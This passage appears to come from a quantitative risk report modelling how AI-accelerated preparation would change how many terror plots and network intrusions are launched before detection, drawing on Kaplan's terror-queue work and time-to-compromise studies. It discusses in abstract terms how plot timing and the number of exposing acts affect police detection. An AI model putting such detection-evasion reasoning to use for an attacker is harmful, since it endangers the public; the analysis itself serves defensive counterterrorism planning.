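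The fraction f is a share of baseline time, which is the time taken without AI. Someone who studied only attackers who use AI would see them spend one month in nine on design, and might enter f = 1/9 and s = 4. The formula would then give 1.09 instead of 1.33.

It also gives only a ratio of average times, which can hide differences in the distribution. AI could reduce the mean of the two-stage plot from 270 days to 135 either by halving both stages or by making one of them instant. If both stages are halved, 7% of plots are ready by day 30 and 38% by day 90. If one stage is instant, the other is still exponential with a mean of 135 days, and 20% are ready by day 30 and 49% by day 90. A model of a race between preparation and detection should therefore keep the stages separate instead of combining them into one value of c.

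### Parallel tasks and alternative routes

Tasks can also overlap. Suppose that, after four months of design, the attacker spends six months getting the materials and, during the same period, five months training helpers. Assembly then takes two months, so the total is still 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 months. Project planners call the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another the critical path, which here consists of design, materials and assembly.

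If AI cuts the training from five months to one, the plan still takes 12 months because the attacker has to wait for the materials. If AI instead cuts the search for materials from six months to two, the training becomes the longer task and the total falls to 11 months, saving one month instead of four. Speeding up both tasks cuts the total to eight months. All the tasks, including those that overlap, add up to 17 months of work. An analyst who entered the faster training into the formula as 5/17 of that total would get a speed-up factor of 1.31, even though the plan would still take 12 months.

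Researchers have applied this kind of planning to weapons programmes. *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon* (Skroch, 2004) uses a large project model of a country seeking its first fission weapon, and shows how the country could finish sooner by expediting critical tasks. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models an opponent who tries to delay such a programme. This "interdiction" lengthens tasks instead of stopping the project, so a delayed attacker is still preparing and can still be discovered.

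When task lengths are uncertain, nobody knows which task will finish last. Suppose an attacker must complete two parallel tasks, each with an exponentially distributed length averaging 135 days. On average, both are done after about 203 days. Halving the mean of one reduces this to about 158 days, although halving one of two equal tasks of fixed length would save nothing. Halving both means gives 101 days. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) includes such uncertainty in its model of a contest over the expected duration of a nuclear weapons project.

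An attacker who has a choice of routes needs to complete only one, so the quickest matters most. *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small Scada Control System* represents an intrusion into an industrial control system as a network, in which each link has an expected time for moving from one stage of the attack to the next. If one route takes 10 months and another takes 12, AI that cuts the longer route to 11 months does not help an attacker who would have chosen the shorter one anyway. If AI cuts the longer route to 6 months, the attacker switches to it, and c is 10/6 = 1.67 rather than the 12/6 = 2 measured on that route alone. A speed-up factor measured on a single route can therefore be too high for an attacker who already had a quicker one.

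### Waiting and starting again

AI cannot make a supplier deliver sooner or cells grow faster, but it may help the attacker start these waits earlier. In the 12-month plan, if the attacker uses AI to identify on the first day which materials to order, the six months needed to obtain them can overlap with the design. Design and training then take nine months and assembly takes two, so the plan takes 11 months instead of 12, even though no task is shorter.

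Escobar and Meeker observe that a complicated chemical process often has one rate-limiting step, and engineers who understand that step well may be able to predict the whole process. They also warn that a curve can fit test results very well and still give nonsense outside the tested conditions. Both points apply to measured AI speed-ups, which usually come from tasks much shorter than a real plot. For example, if the slowest step in a plan is a delivery, a speed-up in writing code is a poor guide to how much faster the whole plan will go.

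Errors can add more time than any single task. Suppose that one round of design and testing takes two months and fails half the time, so that the attacker has to repeat it. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and the expected time is four months. Suppose that AI then halves the length of a round to one month:

| Chance that a round fails, with AI | Expected time | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
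| 20% | 1.25 months | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2 months | 2 |
| 75% | 4 months | 1 |
| 80% | 5 months | 0.8 |

If AI also finds mistakes, it saves more time than faster rounds alone would, but if it introduces enough new mistakes, the attacker finishes later than without it.

Errors that stay hidden until the end add the most time, because the attacker then has to repeat work that AI did not speed up. Suppose a design fault shows up only after assembly and forces the attacker to restart the whole plan. If the plan takes 12 months at the baseline and the chance of such a fault is 10%, the expected time is 12/0.9 = 13.3 months. If AI shortens the plan to nine months but raises the chance of a fault to 30%, the expected time is 9/0.7 = 12.9 months. Almost all of the three-month saving is lost, but a trial that timed only the design stage would still show a fourfold speedup.

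### Research on time-to-compromise

Since the early 1990s, computer security researchers have tried to measure the time attackers need to break into a system, which they call the time-to-compromise. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment in which final-year computer engineering students attacked 22 Unix workstations while other people used them as normal. The students had ordinary user accounts and reported what they did.

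The researchers argue that elapsed time alone is the wrong measure of security, because time when nobody is attacking is no evidence of how well a system resists attack. They propose measuring effort, which combines working time with skill, experience, money and other resources. To use effort data in a model of preparation time, an analyst has to convert effort into calendar time. Forty hours of work take one week for a full-time attacker and ten weeks for someone who works four hours a week. Halving the hours with AI halves the calendar time only if the attacker keeps working the same number of hours a week.

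*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to suggest that attacks have three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and finally have to invent new ones. The researchers expect breaches to be much more likely in the standard phase than in the other two. Times between breaches in that phase fitted an exponential distribution, so doubling the speed there would have the same effect as doubling the hazard.

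The time for the whole attack is not exponentially distributed, because the attacker has to learn first. Suppose learning takes 40 hours and the first breach then takes another four on average. AI that halves only the time spent on standard attacks reduces the average total from 44 hours to 42. If it halves only the learning time, the average total falls to 24.

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, built a model to estimate how much security improvements had helped a small industrial control system. They give the attacker one of three tasks, depending on what is available:

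| Attacker's situation | Assumed distribution | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Has a working exploit for a known flaw | beta | 1 day |
| Knows of a flaw but has to find or write an exploit | gamma | 5.8 days per flaw tried |
| Has to wait for or discover a new flaw | exponential | about 30 days between new flaws, plus 5.8 days for an exploit |

The researchers chose the beta and gamma distributions because their shapes seemed plausible, and did not fit them to observed attacks. The mean of one day is also somewhat arbitrary, though it is partly based on Jonsson's experiments, in which pairs of amateurs needed about four hours for a breach. The exponential distribution had some support from earlier research, which could not reject the hypothesis that new flaws are discovered at a constant rate.

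They then averaged the three times according to how likely each situation was. The most exposed component had 19 relevant flaws, and they estimated that an expert would have a working exploit for at least one of them with probability 60%. The expected time is therefore about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8 = 2.9 days. The security improvements removed eight of the 19 flaws. In days, the estimates were:

| Attacker | Original system | Improved system | No known flaws |
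|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

McQueen and colleagues did not validate these numbers against real attacks, but their model can help estimate where faster exploit-writing would matter. If AI halves the 5.8 days, the expert's expected time on the original system falls from 2.9 days to about 1.8, so c is about 1.7. With no known flaws, it falls only from 21.0 days to 18.1, or c = 1.16, because the expert spends most of the time waiting for a new flaw. Patching therefore lengthens the attack and leaves a smaller share of it for AI to speed up.

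For a novice facing a system with no known flaws, halving the 5.8 days saves less than 2% of the 193 days. The researchers assume that novices can use only 15% of new flaws, so a novice usually has to wait for several. If AI let a novice use every flaw that an expert can, the wait would fall to the expert's 21 days, a ninefold speed-up. In data on attack times, this gain in skill would look like a gain in speed.

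Later researchers have revised the model. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* addresses mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original, and Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt updated the model for industrial systems in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*. Other researchers started from different assumptions. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification*, for example, divides an intrusion into phases with uniform distributions and lets the defender detect the attacker in each phase.

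*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) tested the common assumption that these times are exponentially distributed, using all the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The exponential distribution fitted poorly. A lognormal distribution fitted the time between intrusions significantly better, and a Pareto distribution, which allows for some very long waits, was better for the time to the first intrusion. Computers that had already suffered intrusions also tended to suffer the next one sooner. With a lognormal or Pareto distribution, rescaling time and multiplying the hazard give different results, so a modeller has to decide which one represents the effect of AI.

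Holm's result doesn't show that any individual attacker's working time is lognormal or Pareto. If each computer had a constant hazard but some were much better protected than others, the weakly protected ones would tend to be compromised first, and the average hazard among the rest would decline, as in the example of skilled and unskilled groups. The records also cover detected intrusions but not when the attacker started work, so they are better evidence of how often computers are compromised than of how long an attack takes to prepare.

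## The race between launching an attack and being caught

Shorter preparation leaves the police less time to find a plot. The resulting increase in launched attacks depends on how good the police are at finding plots and how much preparation times vary.

### The share of plots that reach launch

Assume for now that the completion rate μ and the detection rate δ are constant, and that the police stop a plot as soon as they discover it. A plot still in preparation then faces a total hazard of μ + δ. The hazards of competing events simply add up, as *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* sets out for patients with diabetes. The chance that neither event has happened by time t is e^(−(μ + δ)t). Multiplying this by μ gives the rate of launches at time t, and adding up over all times gives the share of plots that reach launch:

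∫₀^∞ μ × e^(−(μ + δ)t) dt = μ/(μ + δ)

If the rates of launch and arrest are both 0.1 per month, half of all plots reach launch. The average plot lasts 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5 months. With no risk of arrest, it would last ten. Plots that reach launch also take five months on average, because slower ones are more likely to end in arrest. Anyone who studied only launched attacks would think preparation takes half as long as it does.

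If every plot needs the same fixed time T, the share that reaches launch is e^(−δT), the formula used in the earlier ten-month example. With T = 10 months and δ still at 0.1 per month, 37% of plots reach launch, compared with 50% under a constant completion rate. The average preparation time is the same in both cases, but with a constant completion rate some plots are ready within weeks, and the police rarely find those in time.

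For any other distribution of preparation times T, the share of plots that reach launch is the average of e^(−δT) over that distribution. A plot with two exponential stages averaging five months each has a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 67% chance of getting through each stage and a 44% chance of getting through both.

In all three cases, the share of plots that reaches launch depends only on the ratio of preparation time to the average time to discovery. Making plots c times as fast therefore has the same effect on this share as dividing the discovery rate δ by c. For example, AI that halved preparation time would raise the share as much as halving the monthly chance that the police find a plot.

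### Kaplan's terror queue

The detection rate depends on how many people are looking for plots and how busy they are. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) models this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Plots are the customers and undercover agents are the servers, but the agents have to find the plots, which the plotters try to hide. A plot that reaches launch is like a customer who leaves the queue before being served.

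The model has five inputs and two quantities derived from them. Kaplan uses δ for the rate at which a single free agent finds a given plot. Here that rate is d, because δ already means the total detection rate a plot faces.

| Symbol | Meaning | Kaplan's example |
|---|---|---|
| α | new plots per year | 100 |
| μ | completion rate of an undetected plot | 1 per year |
| f | number of agents | 30 |
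| d | rate at which one free agent detects one particular plot | 0.1 per year |
| ρ | rate at which the police stop a plot once an agent has detected it | 4 per year |
| X | undetected plots in progress | 40 on average |
| Y | detected plots that the police have not yet stopped, equal to the number of busy agents | 15 on average |

New plots arrive as a Poisson process. An "agent" can be an officer, an informant or a team that works as a unit. An agent who detects a plot stays with it until the police stop it, which takes three months on average in the example, and cannot look for other plots in the meantime. If Y of the f agents are occupied in this way, f − Y are free to search, and the detection rate for each undetected plot is δ = d(f − Y), where d is the rate for one free agent.

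Over a long period, as many plots must end as begin, and agents must become free as often as they become busy. This gives two equations:

α = μX + ρY

d(f − Y)X = ρY

With Kaplan's inputs, the solution is X = 40 and Y = 15. Plotters launch 1 × 40 = 40 attacks a year and the police stop 4 × 15 = 60 plots, so 40% of plots end in an attack. The simple formula gives the same share, since δ is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 per year and μ/(μ + δ) is 1/2.5, or 40%.

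Kaplan assumes that the police always stop a detected plot in time, which becomes harder to believe as plots get faster. He also treats every launched attack as a success, so the number of launches must be multiplied by p to get annual risk as the term is used here.

Solving the equations again with one input changed shows how speed differs from other influences:

| | New plots per year | Free agents | Plots stopped | Attacks launched |
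|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's example | 100 | 15 | 60 | 40 |
| Plots twice as fast | 100 | 18 | 48 | 52 |
| Twice as many plots | 200 | 8 | 88 | 112 |
| Twice as many agents | 100 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

If δ stayed at 1.5 per year, doubling the speed of plots would raise the number of launches to 57. In the model it rises only to 52, because agents detect fewer of the faster plots, which leaves more agents free to search. Doubling the number of plots keeps more agents busy, so δ falls by almost half and launches rise by a factor of 2.8. In this example, AI that persuaded twice as many people to start a plot would therefore do far more damage than AI that made each plot twice as fast.

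These are long-run averages, and a sudden change would at first push the attack rate above them. If all 40 undetected plots doubled their speed overnight, plotters would at first launch attacks at a rate of 80 a year. The rate would then fall towards 52 as the number of undetected plots shrank, with most of the fall in the first year.

Agents also waste time on false leads, some of which terrorists plant deliberately. Kaplan adds these to the model and illustrates it with suicide bombings in Israel. Between 2000 and 2007, bombers carried out an average of 19 attacks a year and the security services stopped another 66, or 78% of the total. The number of agents is secret, so he assumes 50 teams. He also assumes three months of preparation per attack and nine false plots for every real one that the teams investigate to the end. On these assumptions, about 37 teams are following false leads at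 any time, four are following real plots and only nine are free. The model would give between four and five attacks a year instead of 19 if there were no false leads. Doubling the speed of plots while keeping the false leads would raise the number to about 31.

Kaplan suggests lengthening preparation to stop more plots, and refers to Israel's checkpoints in the West Bank. Kaplan's slides on *Terror Queues* list delaying terrorists, better detection, quicker interdiction and more agents as ways to reduce attacks. AI that shortened preparation would undo some of that delay.

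Later versions let both sides adjust. *Staffing models for covert counterterrorism agencies* (Kaplan, 2013) models how many agents it takes to prevent a given share of attacks. *Optimal control of a terror queue* (Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues, 2016) lets the government change that number over time, and *Differential Terror Queue Games* (Wrzaczek, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) lets terrorists choose their attack rate in response. A government that could hire quickly might therefore offset part of a speed-up, at a cost.

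### How long plots last

Applying such a model to real plots requires knowing how long they last. Kaplan's 2012 study began with US federal terrorism prosecutions between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011. Most of the jihadi cases concerned offences such as giving material support to a terrorist organisation and involved no specific plan to attack the United States. Kaplan found 26 cases with such a plan and added nine plots from another list. Of these 35 plots, 28 ended in arrests and seven in an attack or an attempt, such as the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010.

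Court records rarely show the day a plot began. Kaplan therefore looked for an early date, before which the plot had probably not started, and a late date, by which it clearly had. For the plot to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, the early date was 3 January 2006, when the men trained with firearms, and the late date was 11 August 2006, when one of them scouted the base. The arrests came on 7 May 2007, so the plot had lasted between 269 and 489 days. Statisticians call such data interval-censored. Kaplan found usable dates for 30 of the 35 plots.

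He assumed that each plot was equally likely to have begun on any day between its two dates, then found the distribution of durations that made the 30 records most probable. He also had to correct for the limits of the study period, because long plots were more likely to be missing from the records. For example, a plot that began in 2010 and was still in progress in July 2011 would not be included.

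A single exponential distribution fitted significantly worse than two successive exponential stages. Kaplan had expected at least two stages, one for choosing a target and method and another for arranging and carrying out the attack. Two stages of equal average length gave the mean of 270 days and the range of 33 to 750 days mentioned earlier. The standard error of the mean was 41 days, and a method that assumed no particular distribution gave a mean of 268 days.

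These durations end at launch or arrest, whichever came first, so they are shorter than the time the plotters would have needed if left alone. After an arrest, nobody can observe when the attack would have taken place. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* gives the example of a cancer patient who dies of something else, so that nobody observes when the cancer would have been fatal.

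Without interference, preparation could take much longer than the mean duration of 270 days. If the rates of launching and being caught were both constant, and launches made up a fifth of all endings, as they did among the 35 plots, preparation would take an average of 270/0.2 = 1,350 days, or 3.7 years. If preparation always took the same time, it would take 543 days. Neither assumption exactly matches the shape of Kaplan's distribution, so these figures only indicate how much the answer depends on the model.

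The time in the records also ends at the arrest rather than at the discovery of the plot. A witness cooperating with the FBI was with the Fort Dix plotter when he scouted the base in August 2006, almost nine months before the arrests. In terms of the terror queue, an agent had already detected this plot and was busy with it. Treating the date of arrest as the date of discovery makes the police look slower at finding plots than they were.

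Informants and undercover agents may also have determined how long some plots lasted. In one of Kaplan's 30 plots, against synagogues in the Bronx, an informant posed as an agent of a Pakistani terrorist organisation and took an important part in the planning. The research institute IIASA describes a later case in which FBI agents posed as fellow jihadists, led a young man along for months and supplied the fake bomb that he tried to detonate outside the New York Federal Reserve Bank in October 2012. Mueller and Stewart (2015), in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, argue that police who infiltrate plots to a large extent create or facilitate them. AI would do little to speed up a plot whose members are waiting for an undercover agent to supply the bomb.

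Finally, the records leave out people who gave up before anyone noticed them. Kaplan excludes plots that fizzle out, and few would have led to a prosecution anyway. These plots matter when estimating the effect of speed because giving up is a third competing risk, alongside launching an attack and being caught.

### Doubling the speed when the police stop 80% of plots

Police arrests stopped 28 of the 35 plots, or 80%. If the rates are constant, δ must be four times μ, because the share of plots that reach launch is μ/(μ + 4μ) = 20%. If doubling the number of agents doubles δ, one plot in nine reaches launch and the police stop 89%. IIASA reports that Kaplan's calculations for the FBI gave the same increase, from 80% to 89%. Each further doubling prevents fewer attacks than the one before, and no number of agents stops every plot.

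Suppose that AI doubled the speed of every plot and left δ unchanged. This speed-up is hypothetical, since Kaplan's plots all ended by mid-2011. The share of plots that reach launch would rise from 20% to 2μ/(2μ + 4μ), or one third, and the share that the police stop would fall from 80% to 67%. The number of attacks would rise by two thirds without any additional plots, and so would the expected number of successes if p stayed the same. The police would need to double the detection rate to stop 80% of plots again.

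If preparation takes a fixed time, the increase is larger. The 80% then means that e^(−δT) = 0.2. Halving T changes the share that reaches launch to the square root of 0.2, which is 45%, so attacks more than double. Higher speeds give the following shares:

| Speed-up factor (c) | Constant completion rate | Two equal stages | Fixed preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 38% | 45% |
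| 4 | 50% | 58% | 67% |
| 10 | 71% | 79% | 85% |

The columns differ because different kinds of plot reached launch at the baseline. With a constant completion rate, most of those plots were already quick and had little to gain from more speed. With a fixed preparation time, all plots were equally exposed to detection, so all of them gain. Two stages, the shape Kaplan chose for his durations, fall in between. The simple formula μ/(μ + δ) therefore underestimates the effect of speed for plots with a long minimum preparation time.

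The 80% is uncertain because it comes from only 35 plots. If they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share that the police stop would run from about 64% to 90%. Across that range, doubling the speed would increase attacks by 47% to 82%, assuming constant rates.

Abandoned plots would make the increase larger. Suppose that, besides the 35 recorded plots, 35 more were abandoned unnoticed, and that giving up also has a constant hazard. Of the 70 plots, 10% reached launch, 40% ended in arrest and 50% were abandoned. Doubling the completion rate would raise the share that reaches launch from 10% to 2/11, or 18%, and the number of attacks from 7 to 12.7. That is an increase of 82% instead of 67%, because faster groups have less time to give up as well as to be caught.

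Plots run by undercover agents have the opposite effect. If half of the 28 arrests came from plots whose pace the FBI controlled, AI could speed up only the other 21 plots, 14 of which the police stopped. Doubling their speed would raise the number launched from 7 to 10.5, or by 50%.

Differences in skill among plotters could reduce the effect even more. Suppose that 80% of plots are careless and the police stop 97% of them, while the other 20% are careful and the police stop only 12%, so the police still stop 80% of plots overall. Doubling the speed of every plot would raise the share of careless plots that reach launch from 3% to 6%, and the share of careful ones from 88% to 94%. Total launches would rise only from 20% of all plots to 23%, because most attacks already came from careful plotters, whom the police seldom caught.

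All these examples hold δ constant, so a faster plot is no more noticeable in any given month than a slow one. Kaplan (2015), in *Socially efficient detection of terror plots*, instead assumes that the hazards of attack and detection are proportional to each other.

### Where the police catch few plots anyway

The benefit of being open to discovery for less time disappears when discovery is unlikely to begin with. If s is the share of plots that reach launch at the baseline, constant rates mean that a speed-up factor of c multiplies the number of attacks by

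c/(1 + (c − 1)s)

When s is close to 1, the result is close to 1, and speed makes almost no difference. When s is close to 0, attacks increase by nearly the full factor c. For a fixed preparation time, the multiplier is s^(1/c − 1), which has no such upper limit. With c = 2, the multipliers are:

| Share of plots that the police stop at the baseline | Constant rates | Fixed preparation time |
|---|---|---|
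| 5% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.24 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 4.47 |

If a criminal runs a 5% risk of arrest before each attack, preparing twice as fast raises the chance of launching it only from 95% to about 97.5%, so the criminal gains little unless the time saved goes into further attacks. A group that needs a year of conspicuous work under close surveillance gains far more from the same speed-up. If the police stop 95% of such plots and preparation takes a fixed time, halving that time raises the share that reach launch from 5% to 22%.

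Good policing therefore makes the number of attacks more sensitive to speed, though there are still fewer of them. With 100 plots and constant rates of launching and being caught, doubling the speed of plots raises the number of attacks from 5 to about 10 if the police stop 95% of plots at the baseline, and from 50 to about 67 if they stop 50%.

### Fewer plots in progress, more attacks

The police may not notice such a change by counting active plots. The average number in progress, N, follows from Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little:

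N = α × D

where α is the number of new plots per year and D is their average duration in years. Kaplan (2011), in *Operations Research and Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of aeroplanes, where the average number in the sky equals the number that take off per day times the average length of a flight in days. The law holds for any distribution of durations, provided that the averages are stable over time.

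For the 30 plots with usable dates, α was 30/9.8 = 3.06 per year and D was 0.74 years. About 2.26 plots were therefore in progress at a time (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 3.6). Scaling up to all 35 plots gives 2.64, which Kaplan rounds to three. Secret plots that ended without an attack or an arrest would add to this number.

A speed-up shortens D and so lowers N, even though more plots reach launch. Applied to the 35 plots, the hypothetical doubling of speed gives:

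| | Baseline | Twice as fast, constant rates | Twice as fast, fixed preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plots per year | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Average duration | 270 days | 225 days | 187 days |
| Plots in progress | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Plots stopped per year | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Attacks launched per year | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The average duration does not halve, because many plots end in arrest and AI does not make those arrests happen sooner. With constant rates, the number of plots in progress and the number that the police stop both fall by 17%, while attacks rise by two thirds. Officials who judged the threat by active cases or arrests would think it had eased.

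A speed-up would be slow to show in the number of attacks. Over a period as long as Kaplan's, the expected number would rise from 7 to about 12. But if attacks follow a Poisson process, twelve or more would occur by chance in about 5% of such periods even without a speed-up.

The terror queue can mislead in the same way. Kaplan proposes estimating the number of undetected plots from the number of busy agents. In his example, every two additional busy agents correspond to roughly one more undetected plot. If plots progressed twice as fast without the agency's knowledge, the average number of busy agents would fall from 15 to 12. Using the old relationship, the agency would infer that about 38 undetected plots remained and expect about 38 attacks a year. There would actually be 26 undetected plots and 52 attacks a year.

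In his slides, Kaplan offers two interpretations of the small number of plots in progress in the United States. Either the threat is too small to justify the spending on counterterrorism, or the spending keeps it small. Little's law allows a third, that plots are short. Three plots in progress could mean four new ones a year that last nine months each, or twelve that last three months each. The second would be more dangerous at the same detection rate, because more plots would begin and there would be less time to find each one.

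Fast plots are also under-represented in any snapshot of active cases. Kaplan's 2011 chapter explains this with buses. If eight out of nine gaps between buses last one minute and the ninth lasts ten, a passenger who arrives at a random time has a 5 in 9 chance of arriving during a long gap, because long gaps take up ten of every 18 minutes. Similarly, if half of all new plots last three months and half last twelve, 80% of the plots in progress on a given day are slow ones. If AI shortened preparation for only some groups, investigators looking at active plots would mostly see the groups it had not helped.

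## Whether detection depends on elapsed time or on what the attacker does

A constant detection rate means every day of preparation carries the same risk of discovery, so an attacker who saves a day avoids that day's risk. Some risks work like this. A neighbour may notice a weapon in a garage on any day it is there, and a member of the group may confess to a friend at any time. Other risks come from particular acts, such as buying a chemical, asking a stranger for help or logging in to a company's network. A shop assistant who finds a purchase suspicious will do so whether the buyer has been planning for a month or a year.

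Suppose a plot requires five such acts, each has a 15% chance of giving it away, and nothing else can expose it. The plot stays hidden with probability 0.85⁵, or 44%. If AI helps the attacker get through the same five acts in half the time, the probability is still 44%, as long as the police have time to follow up a report before launch. It is often unclear whether detection depends on elapsed time or on the attacker's acts, and SaferAI's experts disagreed on whether speed reduces detection while an intruder is gaining higher access rights in a network.

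### Hazards that rise together

Governments can use Kaplan's 2015 staffing model to work out how many agents they need to detect a given share of plots. Kaplan assumes that the hazards of attack and detection are proportional. According to the abstract of Kaplan's earlier talk, *Terror Queue Staffing and the Duration of Terror Plots* (2013), this means that the chance of detecting a plot at any instant is proportional to the chance of an attack at that instant.

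If h(t) is the hazard of attack at time t, the hazard of detection is κ × h(t), where κ is a constant. Among the plots that end at any given moment, one in every 1 + κ ends in an attack. Because this holds at every moment, it also holds for all plots together:

share of plots that reach launch = 1/(1 + κ)

With κ = 4, 20% of plots reach launch and the police catch 80%, as in Kaplan's data on 35 plots. The formula holds whether h(t) is constant, rises or falls. Kaplan needed that flexibility because a two-stage model fitted his plot durations better than a constant hazard. In that model, the total hazard starts at zero and rises. With κ = 4, the hazard of detection would be about 0.11% per day after 30 days and 0.40% per day after 270 days, so a plot becomes easier to find as it gets closer to launch.

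Now suppose that AI doubles the speed of every stage. The hazard of attack becomes 2h(2t), because the plotters reach each stage in half the time and leave it twice as fast. If detection depends on what the plotters are doing, its hazard becomes κ × 2h(2t). The ratio of the detection hazard to the attack hazard is still κ, so the police still catch 80% of plots, although the average duration of a plot falls from 270 days to 135.

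Proportional hazards do not guarantee this result. Two constant rates are also proportional, since their ratio is the same throughout a plot. If AI doubles the completion rate μ and leaves the detection rate δ unchanged, the hazards remain proportional, but κ falls from 4 to 2 and the police catch only 67% of plots, as in the earlier example. Kaplan's assumption concerns how the two hazards change during a plot. To predict the effect of AI, a modeller also needs to know whether κ stays the same when plotters work faster, and cannot learn this from data on plots that ended by 2011.

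The answer affects how many agents a government needs. If κ is proportional to the number of agents free to search, a speed-up that halves κ doubles the number needed to keep catching 80% of plots. A speed-up that leaves κ at 4 requires no extra agents. Kaplan weighs the cost of agents against the benefit of preventing attacks. In a blog post quoted in INFORMS's *The economics of terrorism and counterterrorism* (2015), he says officials proclaim "zero tolerance" for terrorism but do not, and should not, spend without limit to prevent it.

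### Evidence from past plots

Sreedevi, Sudheesh and Dewan (2021), in *A Non-Parametric Test for Independence of Time to Failure and Cause of Failure*, cite a theorem that the time of a failure is independent of its cause if and only if the hazards of the different causes are proportional. So if the hazards of arrest and attack are proportional, plots ending in arrest should last as long, on average, as plots ending in an attack, which researchers can check.

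Kaplan's study of plot durations lists 30 plots, five of which ended in an attack or an attempt, from the shoe bomb of December 2001 to the Times Square car bomb of May 2010. Taking the midpoint between the earliest and latest possible start of each plot, these five lasted about 190 days on average and the other 25 about 295 days. Shorter plots may therefore have been more likely to reach launch, but with only five such cases, a difference this large could easily be due to chance. Some arrests also came long after the FBI knew of the plot, as in the Fort Dix case, so a plot's duration can overstate how long it took to detect.

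*Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2016) describes a database of US federal court cases that covers 563 completed, failed or foiled incidents and 4,305 preparatory acts. In a preliminary analysis of 143 incidents, recruitment generally came early, while meetings and the acquisition of weapons or explosives were concentrated in the later stages. If these later acts expose plots, the hazard of detection should rise as the attack approaches, as it does in Kaplan's model.

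Timing also differed between groups. Half of the acquisitions of weapons or explosives for environmental attacks took place in the last 12 days before the attack, compared with the last 113 days for attacks linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda. Smith and colleagues proposed testing separately whether plots fail more often when they involve more acts and whether they fail more often when they take longer. They also asked whether terrorists are safer spreading their acts out or committing them in a "flurry" just before the attack, and had found no earlier research on the question.

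There is some evidence that the number of acts matters. Using the same database, Klein, Gruenewald and Smith (2016), in *Opportunity, Group Structure, Temporal Patterns, and Successful Outcomes of Far-Right Terrorism Incidents*, found that successful far-right attacks in the United States tended to involve fewer preparatory acts than those that failed or that the police foiled. This is consistent with acts leading to detection, but plots with fewer acts may also have been shorter, so elapsed time could explain the finding too. Police also record more of what plotters do when they are watching them, which could make foiled plots appear to involve more acts than successful ones.

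### Combining time and acts

Most plots probably face both kinds of risk. Suppose that a plot needs K acts, that each gives it away with probability q, and that there is also a constant detection rate δ throughout the preparation time, which is T at the baseline. If all these risks are independent, then

chance of staying undetected = (1 − q)^K × e^(−δT/c)

The speed-up factor c appears only in the second part. For a plot with K = 5, q = 0.15, T = 8 months and δ = 0.1 per month, δT is 0.8, and the chance of staying undetected is 0.444 × 0.449, or 20%. If AI doubles the speed (c = 2), the chance rises to 0.444 × 0.670, or 30%.

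The next table compares this plot with two others that have the same 20% chance at the baseline. One can be detected only at a constant rate over time, and the other only through what the attacker does.

| Speed-up factor (c) | Constant detection rate only | Both risks | Acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 45% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 67% | 36% | 20% |
| 10 | 85% | 41% | 20% |
| no limit | 100% | 44% | 20% |

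An analyst who knew only that 20% of plots stay undetected could therefore predict anything from no effect of AI to a fivefold increase. To estimate the effect, the analyst would also need to know how the police found the other 80%.

In this formula, q is the chance that an act leads the police to stop the plot, which is much lower than the chance that somebody finds the act odd. According to a government audit that Kaplan quotes in his slides, the FBI documented about 108,000 potential terrorism-related threats between July 2004 and November 2007, and the overwhelming majority had no connection to terrorism. A real warning can easily get lost among so many reports. In a computer intrusion, most of the noticeable acts, such as logins, come after launch, so the formula describes part of the success probability p instead of the share of plots that reach launch.

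Governments can also make plotters carry out more acts that might expose them, for example by requiring an identity check on a purchase. In an article by IIASA (2014), Kaplan says that agencies can make it more likely that terrorists "will show themselves", even without knowing how many there are or where. With q = 0.15, one more act lowers the chance of staying undetected from 20% to 17% for the slow plot and from 30% to 25% for the fast one. Both fall by the same proportion, so this kind of defence does not weaken when attackers get faster. Cancelling the gain from doubling the speed would take two or three extra acts.

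### Haste that attracts attention

The formula assumes that acts are no more suspicious when they come close together. But a bank may block a card after many payments in one hour, even if the same payments spread over several months would look normal. Similarly, security software can raise an alarm at a burst of network traffic. People in a hurry also make mistakes and have less time to notice them.

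If doubling the speed raises q from 15% to 21.5% in the example, the chance of staying undetected is again 20%, so the attacker gains nothing. If q rises to 25%, the chance falls to 16%, which is worse than working slowly. Haste may also make the whole plot more conspicuous. If working twice as fast triples the daily risk of discovery and q stays at 15%, the chance of staying undetected is only 13%.

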